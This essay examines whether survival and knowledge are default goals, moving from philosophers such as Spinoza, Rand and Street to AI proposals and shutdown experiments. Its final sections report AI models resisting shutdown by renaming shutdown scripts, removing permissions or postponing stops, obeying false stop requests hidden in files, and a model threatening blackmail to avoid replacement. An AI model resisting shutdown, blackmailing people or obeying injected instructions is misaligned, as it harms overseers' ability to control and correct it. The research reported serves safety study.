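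For example, a school leaver may want a career she can care about, which takes more than filling in forms. She has to come to care about something, perhaps midwifery, for its own sake. Her reason for acquiring this end is that it gives her the kind of career she wanted, but once she has the end, she doesn't think of safe births as a means to an interesting life.

A person could acquire a love of knowledge in this way. A graduate student who wants only a salary may give up during the third dull year of an experiment that she might have finished if the question fascinated her. She therefore has some reason to let herself become fascinated. Her reason, like the one Worsnip's angel offered, concerns the benefits of an attitude and leaves open whether the attitude fits its object. But it is a good reason to spend time with people who love the subject.

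This doesn't help Mijic much, because a thing can be useful even when wanting it for itself is not. Hardly anyone benefits from being a miser, for example, even though nearly everyone finds money useful. Whether someone benefits from loving knowledge, or from wanting to live no matter what, depends on the person and her circumstances, and we can't settle it by counting the agents who find knowledge or survival useful.

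### Can any mind have any goal?

Both sides of the argument with Mijic assumed that an agent could be extremely intelligent and want only paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes this assumption explicit. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at working out how to achieve things. The thesis resembles Hume's view that reason doesn't supply our ends, but it covers only this practical skill and leaves aside any richer sense of "reason".

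The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely, or that an agent will keep whatever goal it starts with. Bostrom thinks a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. The thesis is also compatible with instrumental convergence.

Some people reject the orthogonality thesis because they believe in moral facts. They argue that a superintelligence that discovered the truths of mathematics would also discover the truths of ethics, and so wouldn't turn the world into paperclips. But an agent might know what is right and not care, just as Foot's guest knows the rules of etiquette and doesn't care about them. The argument also needs the premise that nobody could grasp a moral truth without being moved by it. If that premise were true, the orthogonality thesis would be false, but philosophers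 have disagreed about the premise for centuries.

A more practical doubt is about what having a goal requires. Someone who tells a machine to make paperclips hasn't said whether a bent one counts, or one made of chocolate, or one too small to hold paper. No designer can answer all such questions in advance, so the machine will have to work out some answers as it learns, and its final goal will then depend partly on how it thinks.

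The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has defended a position of this sort, which she calls the obliqueness thesis. She rejects both the orthogonal view, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, and the diagonal view, that all agents would move towards the same goals as they became more intelligent. Real agents have limited time to think, and in her view they don't divide neatly into a part that holds beliefs and a part that holds values. When their understanding improves, the concepts they use to frame their goals may change too.

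Suppose a sailor has sworn to reach the edge of the world and then learns that the world is round. He can't keep his goal as he first understood it, but what he has learned doesn't determine his next one. He might decide to sail all the way round, reach the North Pole, or stay at home. If Taylor is right that goals shift as knowledge grows, we can't assume that a very intelligent agent would still want what it wanted at first. But it wouldn't follow that the sailor, or anyone else, would end up wanting knowledge.

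### Which agents will be left?

The British philosopher Nick Land thinks that goals converge on the same things Mijic had in mind. In his blog post "Against Orthogonality", whose central passages are quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues from history that nature has produced final values only through the "hypertrophy", or overgrowth, of means. He also argues that an intelligence devoted to becoming more intelligent will outcompete one that works for some other goal, so only the first kind will last. This second argument depends on which agents will survive, whereas Mijic asked what most possible agents would want.

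Land's historical reason works against him. *Of Machines and Monkeys* finds it plausible, if there is nothing beyond nature, that altruism, justice and love arose because they helped our ancestors pass on their genes. But if means grow into ends, new ends now exist. People probably began to cook because it made food safer and easier to digest, and some people now spend a week on a wedding cake. Land's explanation of where such purposes came from is no reason to call them unreal, so he has to rely on competition to get rid of them.

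Competition can be severe. Suppose two groups of machines start equal in number. The growers put everything they produce into making more and better machines, and double their numbers each year. The builders spend a tenth of their output on monuments, so their numbers rise by only 90% a year. After 20 years there are nearly three growers for each builder, and after a century there are about 170. The builders' numbers keep rising as long as there is room for everyone, but if room runs out and the growers can take what they need, the builders may disappear.

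But a builder that foresees this can delay building its monuments. It can grow as fast as the growers do so that it can build much larger monuments once it is safe. Selection acts on what agents do, so it doesn't favor growers over patient builders, who behave the same way. It removes only impatient builders, and the values that spread may be as varied as before. Similarly, if a machine regards its determination to build monuments as part of what it is, preserving itself will eventually require building some. Land's best answer is that the competition may never end, in which case the builder would wait forever and its final goal would have no effect. That possibility is disturbing, but it depends on how many competitors there are and whether they can reach an agreement.

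It is also doubtful that selection favours intelligence for its own sake. Thinking uses resources, as Bostrom's sea squirt illustrates. A company that loved research so much that it kept funding it after it stopped being profitable would lose ground to one that treated research as an investment. Likewise, an agent that valued its own intelligence as an end would sometimes acquire more of it than it could use, and would lose to an agent that valued intelligence only as a means. The trustees made the same mistake with their £100. If competition is as fierce as Land believes, those who turn means into ends should be at a disadvantage.

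Land's readers have argued over whether anything can restrain the competition. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested that, in principle, a body could have an immune system that never lost to an infection, and a world government could decide what becomes of the universe. A defender of Land asked how either would limit variation and selection, and thought the only alternative was lukewarm stagnation. Benson-Tilsen answered that people already replace ideas in their heads without anybody dying, and that when his values change, he usually endorses the change by appealing to more abstract values that stay the same. His opponent wondered whether any such values had lasted since our ape-like ancestors.

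Benson-Tilsen seems right that selection needn't be unlimited. A government only has to prevent the kinds of variation that would overthrow it. But it has to keep succeeding, and if it had even a 1% chance of failing each century, it would probably fail within 7,000 years. Land's prediction is therefore hard to rule out over very long periods. It is much less secure over the next few centuries, and people who cite it tend not to say which period they mean.

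Land's critics also ask why a superintelligence with no competitors would abandon its original goal to cultivate itself. Land relies on the argument that some means are useful for almost any goal. Omohundro and Bostrom expect capable agents to protect their final goals as one of those means, so a machine that wants paperclips should go on wanting them. One of Yudkowsky's readers replied that meditation can teach people to see through their desires and stop being ruled by them, and that a machine able to examine itself might do the same. The physicist Max Tegmark has similarly suggested that a machine that understood itself well enough might find the goals we gave it banal, much as people understand the evolutionary purpose of sex and use contraceptives anyway. These comparisons give some reason to doubt that goals are stable, but the doubt presumably extends to self-improvement and the other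 goals Land favours.

Even if the growers inherit the universe, it doesn't follow that they deserve to. *Of Machines and Monkeys* grants that Land may be right about nature but denies that he could know there are no purposes beyond it. It argues that either something transcendent, which would have to be God, gives us our purposes, or nothing does and we are free to choose whatever goals we like, such as loving our neighbours. This leaves out a third option, since philosophers have defended moral reasons that depend on neither God nor choice. But it is a fair reply to Land, because if nature sets no purposes that bind us, it doesn't oblige us to make ourselves more intelligent either.

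A commenter on the post, defending Land's side, argued that since intelligence is what survives, even people who don't care about maximising it would do well to favour it. This is a hypothetical imperative, which applies only to people who want to be among the survivors. A Cornish speaker in 1700 who foresaw that English would replace her language might sensibly have taught her children English so that they could find work, but she would have had no reason to think it the better language for singing them to sleep.

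## Is survival a default value for human beings?

Most people want to go on living, and many would want to even if nobody needed them for anything. Survival is therefore a default goal for human beings in the sense that we should expect them to have it. But to presume that the goal is justified, we need a reason to value survival, and the fact that people value it may not be one.

### Striving to persist

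The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza held in his *Ethics* (1677) that each thing strives, as far as it can, to go on existing. He called this striving *conatus* and identified it with the thing's essence. He argued that nothing in a thing's own nature could destroy it, so its destruction must come from outside. Seneca opened his veins because a tyrant ordered him to, and Spinoza thought that other people who kill themselves also give way to external causes, some of them hidden.

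Octopuses seem to contradict Spinoza's rule that a thing can be destroyed only by an external cause. In many species the female stops eating after she lays her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky reported that females started eating again and lived longer if he removed their optic glands, so the mother apparently dies from a cause inside her own body. Spinoza could reply that the gland is not part of her essence. But if he counts as essential only what keeps her alive, his rule is true by definition and we learn nothing from it about octopuses.

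Even if everything did strive to persist, it wouldn't be clear what anyone ought to do about it. Spinoza says that we judge things good because we strive for them, rather than the other way around. If a prisoner on hunger strike can't help trying to survive, nobody needs to tell her that she ought to. If she can help it, and would rather starve than betray her cause, then on Spinoza's account she will judge the cause to be the greater good. He would say that she has misunderstood her own advantage, but a universal tendency to persist wouldn't be enough to show that.

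Spinoza also links survival to knowledge. He says that when the mind reasons, it strives only to understand and counts as useful only what helps it understand. He adds that a free person wouldn't act treacherously even to escape death. By this point, preserving oneself means something closer to staying rational than to staying alive, so a reader who accepts this still has no general reason to live as long as possible.

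The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes drew a more modest conclusion. In *De Cive* (1642) he compared the impulse to avoid death to the one that makes a stone fall, and inferred that nobody deserves blame for acting on it. *Leviathan* (1651) defines the right of nature as each person's liberty to use his own power to preserve his life. Nobody is obliged to use a liberty, so a condemned man may fight the hangman but does no wrong by walking quietly to the scaffold. Even this permission depends on a moral premise, that we shouldn't blame people for what they can't help.

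Hobbes does add laws of nature, which forbid people to destroy their own lives. But he says they are improperly called laws, unless we think of them as God's commands, because they are conclusions about what helps people preserve themselves. That makes them hypothetical imperatives, like the advice to Foot's traveller about his train.

### Needed for every value, or the highest value?

Ayn Rand (1964), the Russian-born American novelist, thought she could derive an obligation where Hobbes had found a liberty. Her argument in "The Objectivist Ethics" goes roughly as follows:

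1. A value is something one acts to gain or keep, so it must be a value to someone and for some purpose.
2. Only a being that faces alternatives can have goals, and only living things face the basic alternative of existing or not existing.
3. A chain of means can't go on for ever, so there must be a final end that sets the standard for the rest.
4. All the functions of a living thing, from an amoeba's feeding to a man's heartbeat, serve one end, which is its own life.
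5. So an organism's life is its ultimate value, and whatever furthers that life is good for it.

She concluded that "the fact that a living entity *is*, determines what it *ought* to do", and considered Hume's problem solved.

To support step 2, Rand imagines an immortal robot that nothing can damage or change. She says it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose. The American philosopher Robert Nozick criticised this reasoning in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, quoted on Check Your Premises, a blog about Rand's philosophy, he objects that she assumes what she needs to prove, that a non-living thing can't be harmed. Rand also draws her conclusion from the robot's immortality, when she should draw it from its inability to change. A being that couldn't change couldn't notice anything or be disappointed,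 so it probably couldn't have goals. But an immortal being that could change might have many, as Homer's gods do when they take sides at Troy.

Step 3 allows ends other than life. A woman may work to buy cello strings and buy the strings in order to play, and playing may be her final end. She has to be alive to play, but it doesn't follow that she plays in order to stay alive. Monod made a similar mistake when he concluded that because knowledge comes first, it matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary adds that someone could consistently regard her survival as a means to a life devoted to the glory of God.

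People have sometimes put other goals ahead of survival. According to Plutarch, Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he came back from Delphi, and then starved himself so that he would never return. He had to be alive to want an outcome that only his death could complete. During the siege of Leningrad, Dmitri Ivanov, who looked after the rice collection at the city's institute of plant breeding, died of hunger among several thousand packets of rice that he and his colleagues were saving for future harvests. Michael Huemer's *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* lists among Rand's premises that anything an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it. By that premise the seeds were a value for Ivanov, and he evidently ranked them above his life.

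Some people also no longer have any goal that staying alive would serve. A ninety-year-old widower in constant pain may have settled his affairs and said goodbye to his children, and may want nothing that another month could bring. Rand could hardly call him irrational. John Galt, the hero of her novel *Atlas Shrugged*, says he will kill himself if his enemies threaten to torture the woman he loves, because he would have no values left to pursue. For Galt, then, life is worth keeping because of the other things he values.

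The best defence of Rand changes her claim. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that life can be the proper standard of practical reasoning without being the purpose of valuing, and he thinks that purpose is happiness. Similarly, a bricklayer checks each course against a spirit level, but her purpose is to build a house. Rand drew a similar distinction herself. In a passage reprinted in the Ayn Rand Institute's *Standard of Value*, the standard is what "the survival of man qua man" requires, and each man's purpose is to live a life proper to a rational being. This is more attractive than bare survival, but a man in a permanent coma survives without living such a life. Step 4 was about amoebas staying alive, so Rand needs a further argument to get from survival to living well.

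Some of Rand's followers also give up the unconditional "ought". New Ideal's *No Tributes to Caesar* explains that a person needs moral guidance only if and because he seeks to exist, and that no moral "shoulds" apply to him without the desire to live. On this reading, Rand gets from "is" to "ought" only by assuming that desire. Like Hobbes, she tells people who want to live what they should do.

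The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas allowed that an individual might have a right to end her life but denied that humanity has a right to end its own existence. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that nature contains purposes, because a living thing has to keep working to exist, and that a world with purposes is better than one without. Human beings are also capable of responsibility. Because responsibility can exist only while there are beings capable of it, Jonas argues that people's first responsibility is to ensure that such beings continue to exist.

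The last step has the same gap as Rand's. Criminal justice requires crime, but judges have no duty to make sure that crime continues. Jonas can answer that crime is bad and responsibility is precious, but then his argument depends on his claim that purposes make the world better. He admitted that he couldn't prove this claim and could only offer it to thoughtful people as a persuasive option. His favourite example of a plain duty doesn't justify the step either. He says that a newborn baby's breathing is enough for the adults around it to know that they ought to look after it, but a generation that peacefully decided to have no children would not be neglecting any baby.

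A better point in Jonas's favour is that extinction is irreversible. If we keep humanity going and he was wrong about its worth, later people can find that out and act on it, whereas nobody would be left to correct the mistake of letting it die out.

### What natural selection explains

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) begins its list of widespread human values with the judgement that we have a reason to do what would promote our survival. Creatures that took danger as a reason to go ahead would have run off cliffs and left few descendants. Street argues that selection gave us unreflective tendencies, which we share with chimpanzees, rather than fully formed judgements. These tendencies influenced what we came to judge on reflection. If we had evolved like social insects, we might have seen our own survival as good only when it was useful to the community.

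Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Realists have to say how these independent truths are related to the evolutionary pressures that shaped our values. If they say there is no relation, it would take extraordinary luck for our values to be correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Her list contains six judgements, each with an opposite we might have held instead. If a coin toss had settled each one, the chance of getting all six right would be 1 in 64, and she thinks the real odds are far worse because we could have made so many other judgements. She also thinks reflection can't solve the problem, because we can test our values only against other values with the same history.

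Realists can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. A Venus flytrap closes on an insect because closing was useful to its ancestors, and we can explain this without supposing that the plant has detected a reason to close. Likewise, valuing their lives made our ancestors step back from cliffs, and that effect on their behaviour explains why the attitude spread, whether or not their lives had value independently of what they cared about.

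Realists have answered in several ways. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) argues that realists are safe whether or not a claim like "pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad" is true. If it is true, creatures that evolved to like what is pleasant will tend to have correct values. If it is false, most of our values are wrong, and realists should accept that rather than treat it as absurd. Enoch (2010) suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Since selection pushed our ancestors to value what helped them survive, their values would then tend to be correct even if they detected no truths about value.

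Enoch's reply may be a reasonable defence of realism, because he only has to show that realists can explain the match between our values and the truth. But it is not an argument for valuing survival, since it assumes that survival is good.

Street doesn't conclude that people should stop valuing their lives. She thinks evaluative truths depend on our attitudes. In the version of this view she uses as an illustration, people are right to value something if they would still value it after testing it against everything else they value. Most people's love of life would easily pass this test, though the widower's might not.

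Whether the evolutionary explanation undermines the valuing of survival depends partly on what that valuing involves. A man who learns that he likes liquorice only because his grandmother gave it to him can go on liking it, since he never thought he had discovered a fact about liquorice. Someone who simply loves being alive is in the same position. The explanation is more of a problem for someone who believes that her survival would matter even if nobody, including her, cared about it, and she needs one of the realists' replies. In neither case does the explanation support the valuing. Natural selection also led male lions to kill cubs that aren't their own, and knowing why the practice spread doesn't make us think better of it.

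### Knowledge and values with a common origin

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) links the evolution of knowledge to survival. He defines values as systematic preferences and traces them to living things' need to keep rebuilding themselves. A thirsty animal, unlike a river in a drought, looks for water. Natural selection eliminated organisms that maintained themselves poorly and favored those with mechanisms for rejecting harmful actions before they proved fatal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, Heylighen calls such mechanisms vicarious selectors because they stand in for natural selection.

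Heylighen argues that animals also need values to learn, because they can't examine everything. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences to consider, more than there are particles in the universe. Animals manage by attending to what matters to them. Their eyes pick out dangers and opportunities, and a foul smell is both unpleasant and an implicit prediction of illness. He concludes that knowledge and values "co-evolved" to serve a single drive towards survival and growth. He also argues that language models have no such drive, because they don't have to maintain themselves.

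This history is plausible, and it counts against picturing the mind as a neutral store of facts with preferences added later. But beliefs and values with a common origin can differ in how well justified they are. Suppose a woman taught her grandson both his multiplication tables and her contempt for the family next door. He can check the tables by counting beans, but the result won't show whether the contempt is justified.

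Street's account of why seeing cliffs helped our ancestors depends on there being real cliffs, since seeing them in the wrong places would have been useless or worse, whereas the account of why valuing their lives helped depends only on what it made them do. This evolutionary history therefore gives us some reason to trust our eyes about cliffs, but no comparable reason to think that our lives have value independently of our attitudes.

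The point about the love of life also applies to curiosity. If selection made us curious, it did so because of what curiosity led our ancestors to do, and we can explain this without assuming that knowledge has final value. Street says in a note that she thinks her dilemma extends to reasons for belief. According to *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), another of Berker's class handouts, a common response is that this would show her argument to be wrong, because what we have reason to believe can't depend on our attitudes. Anyone persuaded by the example of the unicycles in Mexico City will sympathise with this response. But even if it is right, the value of knowledge would still need a separate defence.

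Heylighen's point about attention doesn't show that survival is a default value either. An animal needs some values to decide what is worth noticing, but values other than survival would do. In his own example, a chess player can ignore most possible moves because she wants to win, and she would play the same way if she didn't care whether she died the next morning.

### Whose survival?

Hobbes and Rand wrote about the survival of the individual, and Jonas about the survival of humanity. Heylighen's drive is towards fitness, which includes reproduction, so it can work against the individual, as it does in the octopus. Selection can even favour an animal that dies to save three full siblings. Each sibling shares, on average, half of the animal's genes by descent, so the three together count for 1.5 times as much as the animal itself if all four have the same prospects of breeding. When biologists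 say that living things evolved to survive, they are using a convenient shorthand, and we can't infer from it that selection made each of us put our own life first.

The claim that survival is good doesn't settle what Ivanov should have done with his rice, because the answer depends on whose survival was the aim. If the aim was to save himself, he should have eaten it. If it was to save as many of his starving neighbours as possible that winter, he should have handed it out. If it was to protect humanity against future famines, he was right to keep it.

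Groups also differ from people in that a group can end without anyone dying. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, and its citizens lived on in two new countries. We may regret the loss of a state or a language, but the case for preserving it usually depends on what it means to its citizens or speakers.

### A presumption that can fail

A presumption in favour of survival is clearest when somebody has to act without knowing what a person wants. A paramedic who finds a stranger unconscious on a pavement treats him at once, with good reason, since nearly everybody wants to live and nearly every plan he might have requires it. Her two possible mistakes also differ in how easily they can be corrected. If she revives a man who wanted to die, he can refuse treatment next time, but a man who wanted to live can't undo being left to die. If the second mistake is nine times as bad as the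 first, she should treat him whenever the chance that he wants to live is above 10%.

Other considerations can override the presumption, as the need to save the seeds did for Ivanov. A valid, recent document refusing resuscitation would undermine it, because the paramedic would no longer have to guess what the man wants. The widower's case is similar once his doctors are satisfied that his wish is settled and doesn't come from treatable depression. Anyone who wants to set the presumption aside has to give a reason of this kind, which should be stronger when the loss would be permanent.

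For humanity as a whole, the presumption in favour of survival is harder to defeat. Billions of people have plans that would end with humanity, no document could record a refusal on behalf of them all, and nobody could reverse the decision afterwards. It is less clear whether the people who would otherwise have been born strengthen the case, because if a generation had no children, as in Jonas's example, those people would never exist to be deprived of life.

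None of this requires the person to value knowledge or reason scientifically. The paramedic would treat Owen as she would treat Ruth, even if she found the almanac in his pocket.

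## What do these arguments show about default goals for AI systems?

The paramedic presumes that a stranger wants to live because nearly everybody does, and because nobody can revive him later if she guesses wrong. Neither reason automatically applies to a computer program. What a program wants, if it wants anything, depends largely on how its developers trained it, and they can usually restart it from a saved copy.

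Suppose a company trains a program to run its greenhouses, and the program learns to block any attempt to switch it off before the tomatoes ripen. We should then expect it to protect itself, even though its designers neither set that goal nor want it. In Isaac Asimov's fiction, the makers of robots deliberately give them this goal. His Third Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, requires a robot to protect its own existence unless this would conflict with protecting people or obeying orders. The makers have a reason for the rule, since robots are expensive, but that expense is no reason to think that a robot's survival matters for its own sake.

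People who make proposals for real machines have more often wanted to put knowledge first.

### A machine that starts out wanting to know

Michele Campolo works on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on suitable values. In 2021 he proposed an agent whose first goal would be to gather knowledge about the world. It could have several conflicting goals, give itself new ones, and revise its preferences as it learned. He compared it to a person who is born with certain drives and later does what she believes is important. If people can learn moral facts by observing the natural world, as moral naturalists think, then Campolo's agent might learn them too and act on them.

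He also suggested testing naturalism by building an artificial scientist, letting it study the world, and checking whether its knowledge came to include statements like "pain is bad". If it found nothing more than a summary of what people prefer, that would count against naturalism. But a machine that studied human beings would soon learn that they call pain bad, so it might be hard to tell whether it had recorded a fact about pain or about people.

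In 2025 Campolo defended a bolder claim, that any conscious agent would act morally if it knew enough. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A conscious agent has experiences that feel good or bad, and it learns to do what leads to the good ones.
2. True beliefs usually help with this, so an agent that learns enough will come to reason reliably and to act on its conclusions.
3. It will also learn what suffering is like, and that others can suffer.
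4. A rational agent that knows this will see that suffering matters, whoever suffers.
5. So it will act to prevent other people's suffering as well as its own.

Step 2 resembles Kornblith's argument that anyone with desires has a use for true beliefs, and Campolo allows that false beliefs are sometimes useful. Step 4 is much harder to accept. Campolo supports it by asking readers to imagine a button that will spare them great suffering, and then a button that will spare a stranger the same suffering, when they will feel neither guilt nor pleasure whatever they do. He hopes readers will press both and thinks much the same reasoning leads to each decision. But readers may press the second button because they already care about strangers. A sadist could know exactly how much the stranger would suffer and leave the button alone for that reason.

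Campolo answers that no cruel person has anything like full knowledge. He asks whether the worst person you can imagine would stay the same after a week of living through the worst experiences anyone has ever had. Such a week would surely change many people, though perhaps by traumatizing them rather than informing them. If someone came out as cruel as before, a defender could say that this person still didn't know enough, which makes the claim hard to refute. Campolo does say that he is probably wrong if people build many different AI systems and none of them ever acts morally without moral instructions. He excludes current language models from this test because, in his view, they don't use their knowledge to decide what matters.

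Campolo has another argument for an agent that suspects nothing matters. If nothing matters, the agent loses nothing by acting morally, so even a small probability that suffering matters should decide what it does. But this rules out only nihilism. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 97% chance that nothing matters, a 2% chance that only its own happiness matters, and a 1% chance that everyone's happiness matters equally. It can have 10 units of happiness itself or give a stranger 12. Keeping the 10 has an expected value of 0.3 and giving away the 12 has an expected value of 0.12, so the agent keeps the 10. Campolo would say that the selfish view deserves less credence than the moral one, but then he has to defend the moral view on its merits. He admits that conscious machines might all conclude that they should act for their own survival.

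If the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could know everything people value and treat it only as information about them, the way a chess player studies an opponent's habits to beat her.

### Interesting enough to keep

Elon Musk has given a shorter argument that curiosity would lead an AI to care about people. In 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. On this argument, an AI that values understanding would have a reason to keep people because they give it more to understand. He compared this with our treatment of chimpanzees, which we could hunt to extinction but try to protect.

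Chimpanzees are a discouraging example. People have cleared much of their forest, and for decades laboratories infected them with hepatitis to study the disease, although the researchers found chimpanzees extremely interesting. Interest in something gives a person a reason to preserve it only as long as there is more to learn from it, and sometimes the quickest way to learn about it is to take it apart.

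Musk could fairly reply that, for some questions, people are most informative when they are free. A sociologist who wants to know how cities work won't learn much by locking up the citizens. But a machine that valued only knowledge would also have reason to study how people behave in a famine, and it could cause one. It would protect people only while that yielded the most information, just as the Saturn probe stayed in orbit only until diving into the atmosphere promised more.

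In a more modest sense, a system is also "truth-seeking" if it states what the evidence supports even when its users would rather hear something else. That is a sensible standard for a machine that answers questions, but the machine could meet it perfectly without being curious about anything or caring what happens to its users.

### Understanding without pursuing anything

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to avoid the gap between knowing and caring by building a machine that doesn't have to care. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a name Campolo had used for his artificial researcher. The proposed system would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for data, another would use the theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty.

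Bengio and colleagues base their proposal on the dangers of the agents that AI companies are now building. Nobody knows how to specify an agent's goals so that it never does harm in pursuing them, and almost any goal may give it instrumental reasons to preserve itself and gain power. Agents that learn by imitating people could also pick up human self-interest. Since these dangers come from combining great ability with the pursuit of goals, they propose building AI that is highly capable but does not pursue goals.

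Scientist AI therefore differs from Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses its actions to learn more and so has a reason to stay switched on. Scientist AI could work out which experiment would be most informative and leave human scientists to decide whether to run it. Training would push it towards accurate probabilities, but it wouldn't set out to obtain anything. If such a system works, it could help produce a great deal of knowledge without having any reason to object to being turned off, so the argument from knowledge to self-preservation wouldn't apply to it.

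Even a system that only makes predictions can influence events. An election forecast, for example, may lead some voters to stay at home, which helps the forecast come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. They also want to fix its training objective independently of its interactions with the real world, so that it gains nothing by steering events towards its forecasts.

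Scientist AI would also check what other AI systems propose to do. Suppose an agent at a chemical works wants to close a valve, and Scientist AI estimates a 1 in 500 chance that this will injure someone. If the managers have set a limit of 1 in 10,000, Scientist AI blocks the action. Scientist AI makes the estimate, but people supply the values by deciding what counts as an injury and how much risk is acceptable, so the arrangement is reassuring only if they decide well.

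A more serious objection is that somebody could easily turn the system back into an agent. A short program could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and ask again. Bengio and colleagues expect some people to build agents despite the risks, which is one reason they want a system that can check those agents. They also argue that, under their research plan, more computing power should make Scientist AI safer by bringing its training closer to a single best solution. But even if the system were perfectly accurate, its owner could still ask it how to poison a reservoir.

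### Switching models off in the middle of a task

Companies now sell AI agents, and researchers have tested how these respond to attempts to shut them down. The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the version that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions.

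OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" lowered its rate to 2%.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment. The researchers suspected that the models couldn't tell whether to obey the shutdown message or finish the maths. They ran 1,000 trials of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of five conditions.

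| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means wiping the model and replacing it with a newer one | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The team counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, so the 93% failure rate in the first row includes runs where the model tried to hand in its answers early. Some failures in the second row were more worrying, such as when Gemini tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. But in 89% of the failed runs in that row, Gemini's written reasoning included speculation that the warning was part of the puzzle. Under the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied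 every time. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on.

One reader thought the researchers had missed the point. In this reader's view, people who worry about instrumental convergence expect a machine to recognize that being shut down would interfere with its work, even if it doesn't value its own existence, and the models had apparently done so. A researcher on the team replied that reasoning about one assigned task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation, which training might produce across all tasks. He saw no evidence of the general tendency in the experiment.

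Both seem right. The results fit Omohundro's prediction that agents will avoid shutdown in order to achieve their goals, but they offer little support for survival as a final goal. A member of the Palisade team agreed that the models had mostly been trying to finish their task, and said Palisade had never claimed otherwise. He added that the instruction about priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. In his view, how easily a behaviour appears also matters, because a determined researcher can find wording that removes almost any behaviour. He said Palisade had found the resistance on about the second attempt.

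Later tests have used more realistic work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming jobs, then tested how seven newer models responded. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time when fixing software bugs, 3.6% on command-line terminal tasks, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, at 11.7% on the terminal tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

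Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the terminal tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may have been reasonable caution, since an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid false stop requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Qwen obeyed none.

### Survival or unfinished work?

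An agent that wants only to finish a job, such as cataloguing a museum's beetles, will resist being switched off halfway through, and so will an agent that wants only to survive. To tell them apart, researchers have to separate what happens to the agent from what happens to the job.

| Situation | If it wants only a good catalogue | If it wants only to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown halfway, with nobody to take over | Resists | Resists |
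| Shutdown halfway, with an equally good successor | Accepts | Resists |
| Shutdown after it has finished | Accepts | Resists |
| The catalogue will be better if it shuts down | Shuts down | Stays on |

Palisade's test corresponds to the first row, and DeepMind's last condition corresponds to the third. In that last condition, Gemini and both OpenAI models always complied. Their compliance counts against a strong survival goal, but it is weaker evidence against a mild one, because a model that cares about obeying instructions might comply even if it would rather continue.

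The programming tests mostly support the same conclusion. Models were least likely to resist when told that their task had been cancelled, which removes the reason to finish it. But that message didn't mention switching the agent off, so an agent that wanted to survive would have had little reason to resist. The developer sessions are stronger evidence, because there models resisted a plain request to stop work more than any other message, though it didn't mention switching the agent off either. Some models also gave unfinished work as their reason. One, Kimi K3, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't handed in its repair. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

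Anthropic published a less comforting result in 2025. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The researchers also tried versions in which the replacement would pursue the same goal, as in the second row of the table. Models still resorted to blackmail in some of these runs, though less often than when their goals conflicted with the company's. This is some evidence of a preference for continuing to run. But the emails resembled the start of a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might have simply continued the story.

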